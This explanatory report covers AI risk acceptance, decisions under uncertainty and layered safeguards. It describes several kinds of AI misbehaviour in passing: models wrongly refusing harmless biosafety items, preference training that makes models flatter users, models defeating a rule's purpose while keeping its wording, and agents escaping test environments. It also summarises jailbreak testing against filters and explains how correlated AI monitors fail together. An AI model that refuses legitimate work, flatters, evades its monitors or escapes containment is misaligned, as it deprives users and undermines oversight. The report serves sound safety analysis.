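
Wider bands would matter less if everyone used the matrix only for a first rough sorting. But when a rating decides whether a company may release a product, a team whose estimate is 0.51 has a strong incentive to find a reason to lower it to 0.49.

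The FAA's table looks like a risk matrix too, but it has two advantages. Each probability band has a numerical range, so two engineers should mean the same thing by "remote". The permitted probability also falls a hundredfold with each step in severity, so a manufacturer can't justify the risk of a catastrophic failure just by showing that it is unlikely.

### Capability thresholds

Frontier AI developers mostly define acceptable risk through capability thresholds. A developer names a level of ability, such as being able to substantially help a beginner make a biological weapon, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some developers use thresholds as tripwires, where reaching one leads to consequences such as stopping development or not releasing the model. Others use them as a ladder, where each level of ability requires a particular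 standard of safety and security.

The main argument for this approach is that developers can test a model's capabilities before releasing it, whereas nobody can yet measure the probability that the model will contribute to an unprecedented attack. Engineers also know from the threshold which safeguards they will need, so they can start building them before the model is ready.

The main objection is that a threshold can lose its connection with harm. The hospital attacks in the previous section illustrate that connection. Criminals there made 100 attempts a year to encrypt hospitals' records, and 3.5% succeeded. If the region had decided to accept no more than five successful attacks a year, we could work backwards from that limit to a threshold. Attackers would exceed the limit once AI-written messages tricked employees into giving up their passwords more than a third of the time, up from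 20%. A developer could test whether its model's messages were that persuasive.

But that threshold is right only while everything else stays the same. If AI made attacks so cheap that criminals made 200 attempts a year, seven would succeed, even if the messages were no more persuasive than before. The region would then be over its limit while the model was still under the threshold. Conversely, if hospitals stopped using passwords, the developer might be paying for safeguards that no longer prevented much.

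Many published thresholds have no such calculation behind them. Ziosi and colleagues argue that this makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate, because nobody can say how much harm a given safeguard should prevent. They point to recent work that would tie thresholds to scenarios and numerical levels of risk. Even with rough figures, this would help by showing which assumptions a developer needs to recheck when circumstances change.

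The capability thresholds that developers set often have no safety margin for abilities that the tests missed, or for improvements that users make after release. Developers also tend to judge each danger separately, so a model could be just below the threshold in five areas and pass every time. Some harms also have little to do with how capable a model is. A mediocre model that sorts job applications can discriminate against thousands of people, and a test of its abilities might not reveal this.

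### Marginal risk

Developers also increasingly refer to marginal risk, which is the risk with a model minus the risk in some baseline situation. If a model explains how to pick a lock but a library book does so equally well, the model's marginal risk is close to zero.

This is often a sensible question. Someone deciding whether to release a model wants to know what the release will change. Withholding information that is easy to find elsewhere may prevent very little harm while depriving honest users of something useful. GAMAB depends on a similar comparison.

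How much risk a model adds depends on the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use many different ones. Some compare a model with what people can do unaided, some with an earlier state of the world, some with their own previous model, and some with their competitors' models. The same model could add a lot of risk compared with a world without AI and almost none compared with a competitor's model.

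A moving baseline can also hide a rise in total risk. If a developer releases a model whenever it adds no more than 10% to the risk from the previous one, eight releases can raise the risk to 1.1⁸, or about 2.14, times its starting level. Every release meets the limit, and no single decision looks responsible for the increase. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Competition can make it worse, because two companies that use each other's latest model as the baseline can each truthfully report that they added very little risk.

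GAMAB is less vulnerable to this because a new train normally replaces an old one. A new AI model often adds to the models already in use, and it may attract new users, so total harm can grow even if each conversation is no riskier than before. Marginal risk is useful for comparing options, but to serve as an acceptance criterion it needs a fixed baseline and a limit on total harm.

### Who should set the limit?

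In aviation, the FAA decides how often catastrophic failures may happen, and manufacturers show that their aircraft comply. Frontier AI developers have largely chosen their own risk thresholds. They know their models better than anyone else, and they can revise a threshold within weeks when a new ability appears. But they also profit from releasing models whose risks fall partly on other people.

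Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies that choose how to measure risk may engage in "risk hacking", picking whichever method gives the most convenient answer. For example, a company could estimate the probability of a harm only from cases it has observed, then collect so little data that it observes none and its estimate is zero. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would make this harder.

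In 2025, Touzet and colleagues suggested that developers model the risks, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance before certifying a system for use. This would draw on the developers' knowledge but leave the final decision to regulators.

A regulator can also limit the total risk from all companies, which no single developer can do. If ten companies each accept a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing the same kind of catastrophe, the combined chance is about 1 in 1,000 a year. Aviation's limit came from choosing a total acceptable risk and dividing it up. Nobody has done this for frontier AI, and risk estimates may not yet be good enough. Estimates in SaferAI's trial sometimes differed more than tenfold, so a developer could pass or fail the same limit depending on whose estimate it used.

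People may still dispute how much risk is acceptable after a regulator has been given the decision, as they have in the British nuclear industry. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) concluded that the government, not individual regulators, must define how much risk is tolerable. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) agreed that the industry had drifted towards "excessive caution without meaningful safety improvements". It gave the example of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's target of 0.02 millisieverts for the yearly radiation dose a member of the public may receive from a site. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The government announced a panel of experts to define tolerable risk for the industry, and plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in law.

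In July 2026 ONR published a draft revision of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), which kept the figures for deaths from accidents. In the accompanying consultation document, ONR (2026) proposed raising the dose figure from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts. It also renamed the lower levels from "basic safety objectives" to "regulatory focus levels", to make clear that they show where inspectors should focus and are not targets for operators. ONR planned to publish the final version by the end of 2026 and to update its risk framework once it had the panel's findings.

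An elected government has a better claim than a regulator to decide what risks a country should run. But the British government wants more nuclear power stations, and it intends to give the Office for Nuclear Regulation a duty to support economic growth. A government that hopes to attract AI companies would face a similar conflict, which is a good reason to publish its risk limits, and explain them, before a particular product is waiting for approval.

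The people exposed to the risk could also help decide how much is acceptable. Touzet and colleagues leave the level of risk to policymakers and democratic deliberation, since it depends on values as well as evidence. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals from 2025 to ask the public what risk is acceptable, for instance through panels of different groups with a stake in the outcome. Few people have a settled opinion on whether a one-in-a-million risk is too high, so a panel would probably do better with concrete comparisons, such as whether a new medical chatbot should be allowed to injure as many people as the telephone advice line it replaces.

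Public panels seem most useful when a community can recognise the possible harms and shares in the benefits. They are harder to organise for a frontier model, because people in every country could suffer from its misuse, including many who will never use it. A panel in the developer's country could set a limit on the risk, but it would have no obvious right to do so for people elsewhere.

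## How can risk be managed when probabilities are unknown?

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for chances that they can't. A champagne maker faces risk because, although he doesn't know which bottles will burst in the cellar, the share that bursts each year is steady enough to treat as an ordinary cost. Someone starting a new kind of business faces uncertainty because there is no such record to go on.

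In this section, "risk" keeps its earlier meaning, whether or not the probability can be measured. Knightian uncertainty, as economists now call it, is an extreme form of epistemic uncertainty in which people know too little for any probability estimate to deserve much trust.

The probability of some AI harms can be estimated from past cases. A company can count how often its chatbot gives a wrong dose, and a city can count robotaxi crashes per million miles driven. A first biological attack planned with an AI model's help would have no past cases to count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, similarly distinguishes risks that have already led to documented harms from risks that are more uncertain but could be severe.

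Cyberattacks fall somewhere in between. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) note in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* that we may know AI can help with certain hacking tasks but be unable to estimate how many more attacks an economy will suffer or how much worse they will be. They attribute this difficulty to the shortage of past cases and the limits of testing, both described earlier, and to the speed at which models change, which can make a harm harder to measure over time.

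Experts also continue to disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are, as Rough (2026) reports in *AI safety*, a briefing for the British parliament. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the pace of change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that governments set up systems for frontier developers to report evidence. Such reports could make some harms measurable, but they would help less with harms that have never happened.

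Many statisticians reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, because anyone who has to choose acts as if they had assigned a probability, and so might as well state it. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a problem with this view. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. The best guess for drawing red is 50% in both cases, yet most people prefer to bet on the urn whose contents they know. Similarly, a 2% failure rate implies the same expected harm whether it comes from 100,000 tests or a panel's opinions, but the panel might say 20% next month. It seems reasonable to state a probability in both cases, as long as the decision doesn't depend on its being exactly right.

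### Releasing now or waiting

Suppose a company has finished an AI system and doesn't know whether it is dangerous. If the company delayed release, it would find and fix any danger. The losses below are invented and include harm to the public and the benefits people miss by waiting.

| | The system is safe | The system is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 100 |
| Delay | 10 | 10 |

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an AI system that might be dangerous. Releasing it would cause a loss of 100 if it is dangerous and none if it is safe, while delaying would cause a loss of 10 either way. If p is the probability that the system is dangerous, the expected loss from releasing it is 100p, so delay is better whenever p is above 10%. An expert who says 15% and another who says 60% disagree a lot, but both should vote to delay. The company needs a more careful estimate only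 if p might be close to 10%.

A decision-maker can also choose without any probabilities by comparing regret, which is the difference between the loss from a choice and the loss from the best choice in the same circumstances. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose releasing a dangerous system causes a loss of 100, releasing a safe one causes no loss, and delaying either causes a loss of 10. The largest possible regret is 90 for releasing and 10 for delaying, so Savage's rule favors delaying.

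The answer depends on the costs:

| Cost of delay | Cost of releasing a dangerous system | Expected cost favours delay if p is above | Largest regret from release | Largest regret from delay | Choice with the smaller regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 90 | 10 | Delay |
| 40 | 100 | 40% | 60 | 40 | Delay |
| 60 | 100 | 60% | 40 | 60 | Release |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 990 | 10 | Delay |
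| 10 | 15 | 67% | 5 | 10 | Release |

If delay costs D and releasing a dangerous system costs H, minimising expected cost favours delay when p > D/H, while the regret rule favours it when D < H/2. The regret rule therefore gives the same answer as an expected-cost calculation in which p is 50%, which is a strong assumption for a rule meant to work without probabilities. If everyone agrees that the chance of danger is about 1 in 1,000, releasing the system in the first row has an expected cost of only 0.1, and accepting a delay cost of 10 to avoid it would be a mistake. The regret rule is more useful when nobody can rule out either a high or a low probability.

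Both methods need some idea of the costs. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Analysts can estimate how much damage an attack would do without knowing how likely it is. With even a rough figure for H, they could calculate the minimum probability that would justify a given precaution.

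The example also assumes that a delay removes the danger completely. If the company prevented only half of the harm, delaying a dangerous system would result in a loss of 10 + 50, or 60, and delay would be better only if p were above 20%. If it prevented only a fifth, p would have to be above 50%. If nobody looked for the danger during the delay, the delay would add a loss of 10 and prevent no harm.

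### The precautionary principle

Governments often respond to poorly understood threats by invoking the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, they agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This commitment is fairly modest, since it lets officials act before they have proof but still requires the measure to be worth its cost.

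Under stricter versions of the precautionary principle, nobody may start an activity until they have shown that it is safe. In the release example, this amounts to comparing only the worst outcomes, 100 for release and 10 for delay. A strict regulator would insist on delay even if its worst outcome were 99 and the danger from release were very unlikely.

Critics object that precaution can also cause harm. If an AI system is good at diagnosis, patients may die while they wait for it. In *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward*, Linford (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI. Most people already accept this trade for cars and medicines. But the remark doesn't specify how many bad things are acceptable or who may be harmed, and Altman's company profits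 from broad access.

Frost (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes a strategic version of the objection, arguing that China and Russia will not slow their AI programmes because of Western concerns, so a country that holds back alone would be at a disadvantage. If Frost is right, delay would be worse for a Western government than it looks, and in the example D might be 40 instead of 10. This would raise the probability of danger needed to justify a delay, but it wouldn't make every delay a mistake. The argument hardly applies to precautions that don't slow development, such as better backups in hospitals.

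The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a more basic objection, that a strict precautionary principle can forbid every option. For example, an ambulance service with long telephone queues might consider using an AI system to sort the calls. The principle would forbid installing the system because it might miss a heart attack. But callers with heart attacks are already waiting in the queue, which is also a threat of serious harm, so the principle would forbid carrying on as before too.

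One reply is to compare the harms on both sides, as the regret rule does. The ambulance service would then ask whether more callers are likely to die with the system or without it, and would no longer treat the existing queue as safe. Another reply is to keep the strict version only for catastrophes, much like the severity-first rules described earlier. Sunstein favours something similar. This helps in most cases, but not when people fear a catastrophe either way, for example if they think slower AI progress would leave them defenceless against a pandemic.

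When probabilities are unknown, it makes sense to ask which mistake would be easier to undo. A company can end an unnecessary delay at any time, but it can't recall a model's weights once it has published them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, however, that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, so precautions can also be hard to reverse. Including a review date makes a law easier to correct.

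### Staged release

A company can release a system to a small group first and watch what happens, rather than releasing it to everyone or to no one. Suppose such a trial results in a loss of 3 if the system is safe, because most people have to wait a little, and a loss of 15 if it is dangerous, because some early users suffer harm before the company stops the trial.

The largest regret from the trial is 5, compared with 10 for delay and 90 for immediate release. The trial also has the lowest expected cost of the three options if the probability of danger is between about 3% and 58%, so a company can make a good decision even if it can't narrow its estimate beyond that range.

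All this depends on the trial revealing the danger. If the trial has only an even chance of doing so, the company will go on to release half of all dangerous systems to everyone, at a cost of 103 each. The trial is then the best option only when the probability that the system is dangerous is between about 7% and 13%. Staged release works well for faults that show up quickly and often, but badly for harm that takes years to appear or needs a determined attacker.

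Frontier developers already release some models in stages. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 after a preview limited to "trusted partners". The US government had requested the limit so that it had time to assess the model's capabilities. It had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities. A preview gives testers time to measure what a model can do, but it is less informative about misuse, because trusted partners are unlikely to use a model as criminals would.

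### Testing plans against many futures

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making for problems such as planning a region's water supply decades ahead. Planners use a computer to test each plan in thousands of possible futures, without first agreeing on a forecast. They find the futures in which the plan fails and change it to cope with them. They look for a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

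The earlier ransomware example illustrates this on a small scale. Criminals got into hospitals' networks through a password trick or out-of-date software, and an average of 0.7 attacks a year forced a hospital to turn ambulances away for weeks because its backups failed. The region wants no more than one such shutdown a year. It can afford either an email filter that halves the success rate of the password trick or better backups that fail one time in 20 instead of one in five.

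| Future | Shutdowns a year with no change | With the email filter | With better backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks stay as they are | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| AI doubles the success rate of the password trick | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| AI quadruples the success rate of software attacks | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| AI triples the number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Attackers learn to delete the backups half of the time | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

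The region can tell that the backups are the better purchase in the first four futures without estimating how likely each future is. Backups help however the intruders got in, while the filter helps mainly against one way in. In the last future neither plan meets the limit, so the region should look for a way to protect the backups, such as keeping a copy disconnected from the network.

Like hazard identification, the method is limited by what people think of, so a plan can look robust only because nobody considered the future in which it fails. Planners also tend to consider probabilities in the end. If one plan fails in a future that seems far-fetched and another in one that seems quite possible, most planners will treat those failures differently, and they should explain why.

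### Requirements that hold whatever the estimate

An engineer can also require a system to survive a particular accident, however unlikely the accident is. Touzet and colleagues call this approach deterministic, because the system either passes or fails. In a comparison of five safety-critical fields, they found that each combines it with probabilistic assessment:

| Field | Fixed element | Probabilistic element |
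|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The reactor must survive specified accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe combined with the worst single failure of a safety system | Estimates for thousands of possible accident sequences |
| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off | Ratings of how likely and severe other hazards are |
| Cybersecurity | Analysts score how severe a software flaw is, largely ignoring how likely attackers are to use it | Simulations of yearly losses |
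| Finance | Banks must undergo tests against specified crises, such as a severe recession | Estimates of how much a bank could lose |
| US Navy submarines | The Navy must have verifiable evidence that the hull will stay watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Occasional estimates for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

Fixed requirements and probabilistic methods compensate for each other's gaps. Fixed requirements cover only accidents that were listed in advance. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant involved a series of equipment failures and human errors that analysts using fixed scenarios had struggled to foresee, and probabilistic methods were better suited to it. In finance, by contrast, the gap is in the probabilistic method. A bank may calculate that it will lose no more than $1 million on 95% of days, but this figure doesn't show whether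 it could lose $2 million or everything on the other 5%. Testing the bank against a specified crash covers part of that gap.

A comparison of established industries shows that they rarely rely on probabilities alone. The Navy goes furthest, refusing to certify a submarine on the basis of probability estimates because nobody can verify them. Cybersecurity fits the pattern least well, since severity scores help companies decide what to repair first but don't guarantee security. The comparison doesn't show how much of these industries' safety comes from combining probabilities with other methods.

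Touzet and colleagues want developers of advanced AI to combine them too, but explain why fixed guarantees are hard to give. A nuclear engineer can use physics to calculate whether the emergency cooling will cope with a burst pipe. AI developers have no comparable design to calculate from, and they can't list every accident a general-purpose model must survive. The model may also find a way around a rule, for example by following its wording but defeating its purpose. And developers can't test directly for some catastrophes, such as losing control of a powerful system.

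Some researchers argue that certain harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and call for research into AI systems that developers could prove are safe. The research seems worthwhile, but zero is a stricter standard than other industries meet. The take-off requirement for airliners, for example, covers the loss of one engine but not both. In 2009, geese disabled both engines of an airliner leaving New York, and it came down in the Hudson River, though everyone on board survived.

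Until such proofs exist, it may be easier to apply fixed requirements to simpler equipment around the model. If a hospital lets an AI system control a drug pump, for example, engineers can fit a mechanical limit on the flow and test it without understanding the model. This works only where the model has to act through such equipment to cause harm, so it would not stop a chatbot from telling a parent the wrong dose for their child.

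### Resilience

A society can also prepare for harm whose source it can't predict. Régis and colleagues presented the *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, developed with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, in December 2026, when governments were under pressure because AI agents had recently escaped from test environments. The guide advises policymakers to strengthen society's resilience rather than focus only on predicting probabilities and impacts to find the best policy. They can do this by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads, and staying able to adapt as knowledge improves.

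The hospitals could take several steps without forecasting which attack will come. They could reduce vulnerabilities by replacing out-of-date software. To limit the spread of harm, they could separate their networks so that an intruder in one hospital can't reach the others, and avoid all depending on the same AI model, because a fault in a shared model could affect every hospital at once. To stay able to adapt, they might keep enough staff who can work from paper records and sign contracts that let them change suppliers quickly.

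In 2023, CETaS's *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a guide for British policymakers, already recommended building resilience at each stage of an AI system's life. Resilience has become more urgent as more organisations rely on AI. Régis and colleagues cite OECD figures showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than people can guard against the risks.

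Resilience costs money, and those who pay for it often did not create the risk. A hospital that buys better backups because criminals have better AI is paying to protect itself from a danger that developers helped create. If governments rely on hospitals, banks and power companies to absorb the harm, developers have less reason to prevent it. Policymakers also still have to decide which services to protect first, which requires at least a rough idea of what is likely to fail.

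Preparation of this kind works best against harm that a society can survive and learn from. A hospital can restore its records after an attack and be better prepared for the next one. If people permanently lost control of a powerful AI system, there might be no chance to recover, so they would have to rely much more on preventing such harm.

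## How do safeguards lower the risk?

Safety engineers prefer some safeguards to others, and Ziosi and colleagues describe the order of preference set out in ISO/IEC Guide 51. Designers should first try to remove the hazard from the product. If they can't remove all of it, they add guards or protective devices. They rely on warnings, instructions and training only for the remaining risk.

Each year, the dose chatbot described earlier answers 10 million questions and leads to about five serious injuries. Its maker could redesign it to display only the official leaflet for the medicine, instead of working out a dose itself. The maker could also leave the chatbot as it is and add a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it, or use a notice to tell users to confirm every dose with a pharmacist.

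Measures built into the product come first because they tend to keep working, whereas guards can fail or people can get around them, and users may ignore instructions. Suppose the notice persuades half of the users who would have acted on a wrong answer to check it first. Injuries then fall from 5 to 2.5 a year. If people stop reading the notice after a month, injuries rise back towards 5, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

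Removing a hazard can also make a product less useful. A chatbot that only displays leaflets can't help someone whose question the leaflets don't cover. Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI developers may often be unable to eliminate a hazard, so they have to reduce its probability or severity instead. Most products end up with safeguards of all three kinds.

### Where AI safeguards act

Ziosi and colleagues arrange AI safeguards in a similar order, starting with the training data and ending with the wider world. Each place corresponds roughly to a link in the chain from hazard to harm:

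| Where the safeguard acts | Examples | Effect on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaving out texts about dangerous viruses | Removes the hazard or makes it smaller |
| Model | Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Makes the hazard less likely to show itself |
| Surrounding system | Filters, monitoring, limits on who can use the model | Keeps dangerous output away from people |
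| Wider society | Published test results, incident reports, hospital backups | Helps people avoid harm or recover from it |

The order is less dependable for AI than for machinery. An engineer who takes a blade out of a machine knows that it is gone. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that developers can keep knowledge of complicated science out of a model by leaving it out of the training data, but that this works less well against simpler tendencies such as abusive language. Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a trained model, a technique called machine unlearning. It suppresses the knowledge in most situations, but determined users can bring it back. A developer who assumed that unlearning had removed the hazard might release a model with too few other safeguards.

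Safety training can even add a hazard. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, partly so that the models refuse harmful requests. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so this training can produce a model that flatters its users. If a parent suggests the wrong dose of a medicine for a child, such a model is more likely to confirm it.

### Layers and shared weaknesses

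Any safeguard can fail, so developers increasingly combine several, an approach known as defence in depth. Combining safeguards helps less if they fail in the same cases.

Suppose the maker of the dose chatbot adds an AI reviewer, a separate model that reads each answer and stops 90% of the dangerous ones. If the answers that get through are as likely to injure people as before, injuries fall from 5 to 0.5 a year. The company then adds another filter that also stops 90% of dangerous answers when tested alone. The result could be any of these:

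| Filters | Dangerous answers that reach users in a year | Serious injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5 |
| One AI reviewer | 100 | 0.5 |
| Two filters that fail independently | 10 | 0.05 |
| Two filters, where the second stops half of what the first missed | 50 | 0.25 |
| Two filters that miss exactly the same answers | 100 | 0.5 |

The added filter is equally accurate in all three cases, but it prevents nine-tenths of the remaining injuries in one, half in another and none in the third. If each further filter stopped only half of what the others had missed, the company would need four of them to prevent more injuries than one independent filter would.

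Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. With ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, the chance of all ten failing at once is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the safeguards always fail together.

Filters can share weaknesses even if nobody copied one from the other, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose 80% of the chatbot's dangerous answers are obvious and any filter will stop them. The other 20% look plausible, and each filter has a 50% chance of stopping each one. Each filter then misses 10% of all dangerous answers, and both miss 5%, which is five times the 1% we would expect if their misses were independent. This is how the company could have 0.25 injuries a year.

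Users can also miss the errors that a filter misses, because the wrong answers that get past it may be the ones that look plausible to people. In the earlier example, 1 in 20 people who received a wrong answer acted on it without checking. If 1 in 5 users acted on these more plausible answers, the 100 that get past a single AI reviewer would cause two injuries a year instead of 0.5.

Engineers found this problem in ordinary software decades ago. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested 27 versions of a program that people had written separately from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a similar result for programs written by 12 AI models. Taking a majority vote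 among five of these programs improved reliability less than half as much as independent failures would have allowed.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the same effect in filters that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. Of 560 actions that the filters should have blocked, two AI judges each missed 59. If their failures had been independent, about 6 actions would have got past both judges, but 29 did. A set of fixed rules missed 75, more than either judge, but only 7 actions got past both the rules and one of the judges, about as many as independence would predict. A company that already used that judge would therefore have blocked more of these actions by adding the rules than by adding the other judge.

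Improving one filter doesn't necessarily make a combination of filters safer. Yang added rules that cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught no more of the actions that any group of three AI judges had let through. Combining different kinds of filters isn't enough either, because the rules missed more than half of the dangerous actions in a technical field they weren't written for. The experiment also had no attacker looking for actions that would get past every filter, so the combined failure rate could be much higher in practice. Developers should therefore test their safeguards together, on the same cases, as well as one at a time.

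### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* lists 2,206 proposed safeguards from 47 frameworks, but it doesn't show which ones organisations use or how well they work. Researchers have measured the effects of a few.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of a model's training data would keep the model from learning it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Their program flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the total in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and kept roughly half of them.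 The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about biology relevant to weapons, and no better than chance on one form of the test. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then trained the filtered models further on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted relearning it more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. This resistance is especially useful for models with published weights, because anyone can retrain those.

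But a model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues got better results by combining the filtered data with a safeguard inside the model, though no combination withstood every attempt they made to defeat it. Their models were also small compared with frontier models, and the questions tested knowledge of facts, not the ability to build a weapon. The experiment is good evidence that developers can reduce this hazard, but it doesn't show how many attacks that would prevent.

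Leaving out biology could also make a model less useful to doctors and researchers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep the omitted material in a separate database and let the model use it only for trusted users.

### Filtering requests and answers

Anthropic described a different safeguard in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One filter examines each request to its model Claude, and another examines the answer. In a test summarised in *Exstill* (2026), which used 10,000 artificial attempts to get around Claude's safeguards, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

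*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs less computation, for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A very simple filter reads signals inside the model while it writes, and passes about 5.5% of conversations to a larger filter. The two filters' errors are more independent than those of two ordinary filters, and combining them worked better than using either alone. Testers spent about 1,700 hours making 198,000 attempts to get past this version. They found one serious weakness, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design, so the rate per attempt fell by nearly three-quarters. No tester found one method that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions.

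These results are impressive, but a rate per attempt can make a safeguard look stronger than it is, because attackers can keep trying. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half of the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a safeguard that stopped 93% of them would give that result, since 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.5. The filter results also come from Anthropic, which benefits from favorable results, although outside testers took part.

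### The cost in refused legitimate use

In a month of real traffic, the newer filters flagged only 0.05% of requests for refusal. Most of those were probably harmless, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, and one in a million is dangerous. At a rate of 0.05%, the filter would refuse 50,000 requests. Even if those included all 100 dangerous ones, 99.8% of the refusals would affect legitimate users.

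Mistaken refusals at that rate may be reasonable for a filter meant to prevent a biological attack, but they would be harder to defend for a filter against mild rudeness. The acceptable rate should therefore depend on how severe the harm is.

An average over all traffic also hides which users are most affected. Someone asking for a recipe will almost never trigger a filter for biological weapons, but a virologist might do so every day. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which AI models screened 200 items for biological danger, half of them harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of the 100 harmless items and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The task was a safety check, so these refusals could leave people less protected. Developers should measure refusals separately for the professions they are most likely to affect.

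### Residual risk and monitoring after release

Once the safeguards are in place, the developer estimates the residual risk and compares it with its acceptance criterion. Feakins and colleagues describe a "risk owner", the person or body that decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. The draft European standard from CEN-CENELEC has providers evaluate each residual risk and then the overall residual risk. Both evaluations are necessary because individual risks add up. A chatbot with ten separate hazards that each cause 0.25 serious injuries a year will cause 2.5 in total. Frontier developers tend to judge each danger separately, and Ziosi and colleagues consider it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to stop a release.

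The risk estimate may be wrong, and the risk may change after release. CEN-CENELEC therefore expects providers to collect and review experience from the use of their systems, so they notice when something needs correcting.

Rare injuries are a poor guide to whether a chatbot is safe. If injuries average 0.25 a year with two AI reviewers, the company could take decades to notice that one reviewer had stopped working and the average had doubled. Checking random answers wouldn't help much either, because only 50 of the 10 million answers a year are dangerous and get past both reviewers. A sample of 1,000 would have a 0.5% chance of including one.

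The company can learn more by counting what each reviewer stops. Normally the second reviewer stops about 50 dangerous answers a year that the first missed. If the first fails completely, that figure rises to 900, or more than two a day, and the company could notice within a week or two. It would still need another way, such as reports from pharmacists and poison helplines, to detect dangerous answers that both reviewers miss.

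Monitoring lowers risk only if somebody acts on what it finds. Ziosi and colleagues describe it as mainly a way to detect problems and pass them on, and cite evidence that only a small share of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response. Timing also matters. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI sometimes runs one of its slower safety checks separately from the answer so that users don't have to wait. Such a check may find a dangerous answer only after the user has read it. That is too late to prevent the exposure, but the check can still help the company block an account or correct a fault.

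Fixing problems after release is difficult for models with published weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes fundamental limits to how well anyone can safeguard or monitor these models. A developer who plans to publish weights should therefore rely little on later fixes.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems have since used it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks for some risks.

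A safety case for the dose chatbot might begin with the claim that it will cause no more than one serious injury every two years when adults ask it about common medicines. The company would then divide this into smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The chatbot produces no more than 1,000 dangerously wrong answers a year | Tests on a sample of real questions, and figures on use |
| The two AI reviewers together miss no more than 5% of them | Tests of both reviewers on the same answers |
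| No more than 1 in 200 users who receive a wrong answer suffers a serious injury | Follow-up of users who received one, and medical data |
| The company will notice if any of these figures gets worse | Records of what each reviewer stops, and practice alarms |

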